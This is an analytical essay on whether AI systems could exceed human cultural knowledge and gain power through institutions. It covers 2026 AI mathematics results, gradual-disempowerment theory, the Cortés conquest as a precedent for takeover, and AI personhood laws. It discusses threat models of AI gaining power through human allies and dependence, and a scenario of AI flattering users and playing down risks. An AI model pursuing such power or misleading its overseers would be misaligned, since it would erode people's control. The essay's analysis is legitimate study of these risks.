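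Patel's 2025 interview with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, gives examples of what such an inheritance might omit. Bitter cassava contains cyanide, and people in South America developed a long process for removing it. The plant reached Africa without that process, and people who prepared the root badly slowly poisoned themselves. The Hadza whom researchers questioned in Tanzania could explain some of how their bows work but didn't understand why the compression of the wood matters. In hunting societies, men run fastest in their early twenties, but the best hunters are in their late thirties, because it takes that long to learn the animals and their tracks.

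A model trained on text would have the cassava recipe, because somebody eventually wrote it down, but much less of the hunter's knowledge. Modern workplaces also depend on unwritten skill, such as knowing which colleague to ask or when a client is about to leave.

Developers can fill some of these gaps by paying experts to write down or demonstrate what they do, training models on video, and letting the models practise. A model may also infer unwritten knowledge from traces of it in text, since thousands of complaints about failed bread reveal a good deal about how dough should feel. So although text directly provides only the written part of human knowledge, AI systems won't necessarily always lack the rest. The gap will probably close last in skills that people learn by handling things or by belonging to a particular group.

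### What Henrich expects from AI

In the interview, Patel argued that AI would be far better than humans at cultural learning, because a very large population of copies could exchange more than words. Patel suggested that people would look as isolated as the Tasmanians to such a population. Henrich agreed that AI "holds great potential for expanding the collective brain", his term for the way a connected population produces ideas, but said he had no strong opinions on how far this would go.

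His doubts concern where new ideas come from. Many inventions began as copying mistakes that worked better than the original, and others came from chance meetings. He cited a study of Silicon Valley in which companies drew on each other's patents more often when their staff went to the same coffee shops. Wars, epidemics and bad weather also force people to try new things. A population of exact copies that avoided accidents might run out of new ideas. He also worried that a way of working copied perfectly within an AI firm might no longer suit the world ten years later.

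Some of this is easy to fix, as Henrich accepted. Developers can run many variants of a system, and they already add randomness to models' answers, but random variation isn't the same as a different point of view. The research on correlated errors gives his worry some support, since the most accurate models made the most similar mistakes. If better models keep becoming more alike, a larger population of them will add fewer new ideas than its size suggests.

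Henrich also pointed out that some of the most important human inventions were ways of getting people to cooperate, and that nobody designed them for that purpose. In his view, one branch of Christianity broke Europe's extended families into small households, which later changed how societies worked. "I'm not sure an AI would have thought of that," he said. On his account, no person thought of it either; it emerged because many societies tried different rules over centuries and some did better than others. AI systems could run such trials faster in simulation, but only if simulated societies behaved enough like real ones.

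### New mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a good test of whether AI can go beyond the accumulated knowledge of a human community, because mathematicians write down most of what they know and others can check whether a result is new and correct.

One of the clearest cases is multiplying square matrices, which are tables of numbers with as many columns as rows. The textbook method takes about $n^3$ operations for matrices with $n$ rows, so doubling $n$ multiplies the work by eight. Mathematicians have looked for a smaller exponent since Volker Strassen found the first faster method in 1969. They had lowered the exponent to 2.3755 by 1990 and 2.3713 by 2024, an improvement of about 0.004 in 34 years.

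In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method for matrix multiplication with an exponent of 2.25, about 0.12 lower than the previous best. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that outside researchers have since proved the result independently. In November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, which settles the exponent at exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected the answer to be 2, so the result can't have come from repeating what the field believed.

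This is strong evidence against the idea that an AI system can recombine a community's knowledge but not add to it. However, unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules of Go, OpenAI's system had learned from human mathematics, and nobody knows how far it would have got without the work of Strassen and his successors.

A result that Google DeepMind posted on 2 December 2026 is more relevant to teamwork. It proves one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about how often certain algebraic structures, called class groups, occur. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), a team of AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano did the work, and a computer checked the main theorems. Groups of agents have clearly improved a lot since 2025, when many failed at routine programming.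 But this was a success for a human and AI agents working together, and it is hard to tell how well the agents would have done choosing their own direction.

In a third case, OpenAI released a proof in October 2026 that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof, but said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which it rests.

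Every mathematician relies on earlier work, so the proof is no less of an advance for doing so, but it can't show what AI would achieve without human culture. Credit also has a practical use, because people publish their ideas partly to be recognised for them. If AI companies use those ideas without acknowledgement, some mathematicians may share less, which would leave future models with less to learn from.

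Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI groups, because proof-checking software doesn't share the blind spots of language models. It accepts a proof only if every step follows, although someone still has to make sure it is checking the right theorem. Developers can let thousands of agents try a problem, discard the failures and train the next model on the proofs that remain. Agents drafting a military strategy or a company's ten-year plan have no such checker, so a mistake they all made could end up in the next model's training data and be repeated by every copy of that model.

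## Whether AI systems need institutions of their own

Institutions let people own things, borrow money, make promises that strangers will rely on, and give orders that others accept as legitimate. A group of AI agents would own nothing, even if they cooperated perfectly. For example, the agents that worked on the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture for Google DeepMind couldn't have rented the computers they ran on, because the law doesn't let software rent anything. An AI system without the powers that institutions give people might stay weak however well it reasoned, unless it could use the institutions people already have.

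### What institutions provide

| What people get | Could AI systems build their own version? | Could they get it through people? |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Only among themselves, since a list of which agent owns a computer won't stop a person unplugging it | Yes, if a person or company owns things on their behalf |
| Enforceable promises | Partly, through reputation | Yes, if a company signs the contract |
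| Credit | With difficulty, since lenders want assets they can seize | Yes, if the owner borrows |
| Command | Over other agents, but not over people | Yes, if an employer tells staff to follow the system |
| Legitimacy | Slowly, if at all | Yes, if an official adopts the system's decisions |

Courts are most useful between strangers. Suppose a supplier pays 90 for some goods and sells them for 100, with payment due in a month. Without a court, the supplier needs a 90 per cent chance of payment to break even. If a court could recover 80 from a buyer who defaulted, a 50 per cent chance would be enough, because half of 100 plus half of 80 is 90. Suppliers are therefore more willing to sell on credit to a buyer they can sue, and an AI system trading in its own name wouldn't have that advantage.

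Reputation can partly replace courts. Merchants traded over long distances for centuries with little legal help, because anyone who cheated lost future business. But an AI system's record of honest dealing belongs to one version of it, and the developer may replace that version next month. AI systems might eventually trust each other more easily than people do, since one program can in principle inspect another, but nobody can yet reliably read a model's intentions from its parameters.

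AI systems can use human institutions much more easily than they can build their own. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff. Luna relies on the existing institution of employment, and its authority over the staff comes from the company that opened the shop as an experiment.

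An AI system would need institutions of its own only if people refused to let it use theirs, and the disagreement is about whether they would refuse.

### Dependence as a check

An AI that needs banks, courts, suppliers and staff depends on people who can refuse to cooperate. This is part of the reason Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits outside an AI system to hold even as the system improves.

Refusal is a much better safeguard when an AI system needs the approval of one particular person or body, or when the people refusing warn each other, than when anybody's consent will do. Suppose 50 banks each have a 95 per cent chance of turning away a suspicious customer, and they decide independently. The chance that all 50 do so is only 8 per cent. A single licensing authority no more careful than any one of the banks would stop the customer 95 per cent of the time.

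People also have to want to refuse, and supervision costs money. Suppose a firm pays 20 for a person to check each purchase its AI makes, and a bad purchase costs 1,000. If the AI gets one purchase in 20 wrong, checking saves 50 on average and is worth paying for. Once the AI gets only one in 200 wrong, checking saves 5, and a sensible manager stops. The manager's calculation doesn't include any benefit to society from having somebody in the firm who could still refuse.

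An AI wouldn't need to found a rival bank or state for people to be permanently disempowered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that each decision to hand something over to AI may be reasonable, while together they weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions and change how AI operates. The loss of influence would count as permanent disempowerment only if people also had no realistic way to regain it.

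### How gradual disempowerment would work

The fullest account of dependence as a route to power comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. No AI system in it has to plot or seize anything. The steps are roughly these:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. People steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because none of these systems can run without human work and cooperation.
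2. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for that work. Firms that insist on close human supervision lose business to firms that don't, and governments fear falling behind other governments.
3. As the systems need people less, people lose the power that came from being needed. A strike achieves little if the employer can carry on without the strikers.
4. Some incentives already reward things that are bad for people, such as addictive products. AI follows those incentives more effectively.
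5. The losses spread. Companies that have grown rich by replacing workers can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes replacing workers easier still.
6. Eventually people can't command resources or influence what happens, and may struggle even to meet basic needs.

Wages have made up about 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues take these figures to show that the economy is still mostly people making things for other people. If AI did the work, people would lose the wages that pay for most of that spending. The process could also start early, because students who expect a profession to disappear stop training for it, and employers then have to automate the work.

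The argument about states is that AI could make them less dependent on people for taxes and soldiers. As an invented example, suppose a government gets 85% of its revenue from people's work and spending, and a harsh new law would reduce that part by a fifth. The government would lose 17% of its revenue. If AI companies paid most of the tax and people provided only 10% of revenue, the same law would lose it 2%. A government with automated police and soldiers would also have less reason to fear that its forces might refuse an order.

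The closest thing to evidence is the record of "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and depend less on taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues note that such governments tend to be freer to ignore the public. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet they have plenty of influence in most democracies because they vote. Institutions can evidently keep protecting people whose labour they don't need, but no country has tested whether they could do so if hardly anyone's labour was needed.

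Obvious remedies, such as taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, may move the problem elsewhere. Citizens would then depend on the state for their living, but the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say over where the economy goes.

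### Would anyone stay in charge?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everybody would. If AIs own nothing, all the income from their work goes to the owners of the companies and computers. If AIs did earn wages, governments could tax those wages. So the likely result is a few very powerful humans. The notes estimate that scenarios in which all humans lose out, even though AI does what its users want, are about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

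The critic's best question is how the last few dozen people would lose control. The leaders of a few governments and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and there would be few enough of them to strike a deal. The theory also depends on AI being misaligned enough to let people down but not enough to seek power. This partial misalignment may not last, since people would set millions of AI systems to work on fixing it.

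One answer is that formal control can outlast real control. Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, asked in an interview with Robert Wiblin how kings who once owned everything ended up as figureheads. The British monarch still appoints every prime minister but hasn't had a real choice for a long time. An owner who can't follow what a company's AI is doing, and has always done well by approving its proposals, may be in a similar position. The comparison is limited, because kings lost their power to other people who wanted it.

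The notes contain another answer, which is that people might come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. Truthful advice would then exist, but few people would take it.

This argument about the last few dozen people hardly matters to most of the world's population. The poorer half of US households own about 1 per cent of US shares, so they would have very little either way if all income went to shareholders. The argument matters more for choosing a remedy, because preventing a small elite from taking everything requires different laws than preventing AI systems from doing so.

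The critic also thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, as human rulers are often selfish or incompetent, and that societies could wait and see, as a gradual problem leaves time to respond. Waiting seems too relaxed an approach, because by the time people notice that they have lost influence, they may have less of the influence they would need to reverse the loss.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the paper describes a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Every feedback loop in the paper makes things worse, but real societies also resist through protest, new laws and refusal to use a product. People also act on what they expect AI to do as well as what it has done. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

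Jedlička doesn't promise a safe outcome, since the resistance might be violent or destabilising and might come before the technology people fear. But if opposition is likely, a forecast that extends today's trends in a straight line is probably wrong about how events will unfold, and *Gradual Disempowerment* gives little help in estimating how much opposition it would take to change the result.

### The conquest of Mexico

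Outsiders have sometimes taken over a society by using its internal divisions. Hernán Cortés set out from Cuba in 1519 with six hundred men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Two and a half years later he held Tenochtitlan, the capital of an empire with millions of inhabitants.

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses Cortés's conquest of Mexico to argue that a conqueror need not begin with more power than everyone else combined. Cortés began with a tiny share of the power in Mexico. He had better weapons, but this was long before the industrial revolution, and much of his success came from finding allies. Many peoples resented paying tribute to the Mexica, who ruled the empire. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés at first and then joined him.

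Cortés also lacked legitimacy, because the governor of Cuba had tried to cancel his expedition. His men founded a town on the coast, and its new council appointed him commander, answering directly to the king. Apart from this very small institution of his own, he relied on existing ones from Spain and Tlaxcala.

Historians attribute the conquest to a combination of causes. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* lists the conquistadors' boldness, their firepower and horses, and divisions within both empires. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed the emperor, Cuitláhuac, and much of the population. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives the epidemic as much weight as military resources and strategy.

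Cortés took Tenochtitlan with far more than six hundred men. By the final siege in 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of native allies. If there were 50,000 allies, fewer than one in fifty attackers were Spanish, and one could equally say that the Tlaxcalans and their neighbours conquered the Mexica with Spanish help.

Many of the 900 were new arrivals. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent roughly a thousand men under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés, who defeated Narváez and recruited most of his soldiers. Weeks later the Mexica drove the Spaniards out of the city and killed hundreds of them. Cortés recovered partly because ships kept bringing men, horses and gunpowder.

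Kokotajlo replies that disease played no part in the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque's capture of ports around the Indian Ocean in the same period. This is fair, but all three of his cases are successes. In 1528 Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men, hoping to do what Cortés had done, and four of them survived. An estimate of how often a small, well-armed group of outsiders takes over a society has to include failures like this one.

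The Spanish conquest of Mexico shows that a weak newcomer can gain power without first building a state, if enough local people see an advantage in helping. The alliance made sense for the Tlaxcalans because it destroyed an old enemy and won them privileges their neighbours didn't get, but they then spent three centuries as subjects of the Spanish crown.

It is less clear what an AI system would have in place of the ships that brought Cortés reinforcements. He could lose most of an army and carry on because a distant society, which he didn't control, kept sending more soldiers. An AI system's reinforcements would be chips and electricity, which people make and could stop supplying if they agreed that they should.

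### How much people had delegated by 2026

Software companies have gone furthest in giving work to AI. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generates three-quarters of new code at Google, up from a quarter in October 2024, and that human developers review it. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

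These numbers are compatible, because AI can write a change that a person asked for and corrected. The 88 per cent is good evidence that people were still involved, but weaker evidence that they would catch a harmful change, because a person can take part in a change without checking it closely.

Medicine has moved more slowly, and with the state's permission. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments, but only from a short list of creams and similar products. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards, and from then on checks a weekly sample. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists two other new pilots in the state, for prescription refills and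 for pelvic floor therapy plans.

Both readings of dependence apply to the Utah scheme. The AI can't prescribe without the state's consent, which the state can withdraw. But the doctor's power to stop a prescription in advance ends after 100 patients, by design, because keeping it would make the service slow and expensive. A hundred patients is also a small test. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 200, there would be a 61 per cent chance of seeing no such mistake among the first 100, and an 8 per cent chance of seeing none among the first 500. That risk is probably acceptable for acne cream, but it would be much bigger if a state used the same numbers for heart drugs.

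### Property and office

An AI system generally can't own property or sign a contract in its own name, and some legislators want to keep it that way. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports that at least four US states prohibit AI personhood. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes a bill that would prohibit it in Kentucky too and stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability. In California, since January 2026, people who developed, modified or used an AI can't defend against a claim for harm by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

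Others want to give AI a place in company law. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a category of non-human corporation in June 2026. Delaware, where more than two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies are registered, has a draft law that would allow AI agents to manage a new type of company under state supervision. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, explains that such a company could sign contracts, own property and be sued. As of mid-November, nobody had introduced the draft in the state's General Assembly, though Markovic reports that it has cleared a subcommittee. The draft has also met the kind of opposition Jedlička expects. James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to the governor in October to demand documents, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

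A ban on AI personhood may not cover companies run by software, because the legal person would be an ordinary company. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, call these companies machine corporations and argue against allowing them. A court can fine or dissolve one but can't send it to prison, so the threat of prison that restrains human managers would be missing. Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable person who has real control over it and is responsible for what it does. They admit they don't yet know how to stop someone from taking money to be that person in name only.

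Another question is who pays for accidents. In a paper presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca points out that many AI companies might run on the same model. If 1,000 companies each had a 1 per cent chance of causing a costly accident in a given year, and the accidents were independent, an insurer could plan for about ten a year. If the accidents all came from one defect in the shared model, there would be none in most years and then a thousand at once. Zucca concludes that the model developer's incentive to prevent such defects matters most, but that under current rules the developer pays only a small fraction of the cost.

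The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems should have some rights because this could make people safer. An AI that can own things and enforce contracts has something to lose from a conflict, and can get what it wants by trading. Institutions would then give an AI a reason to cooperate, whereas Hoel and Aguirre see them as a source of power to withhold from AI. Salib and Goldstein's argument works best while people still have something to sell that AI systems can't produce more cheaply, a condition that Kulveit and colleagues expect to disappear.

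Only humans hold public office, with one partial exception. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, an AI system meant to handle public tenders. The decree made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella, which left a person legally in charge, but a company can still lose a tender on Diella's advice without Rama having read the file.
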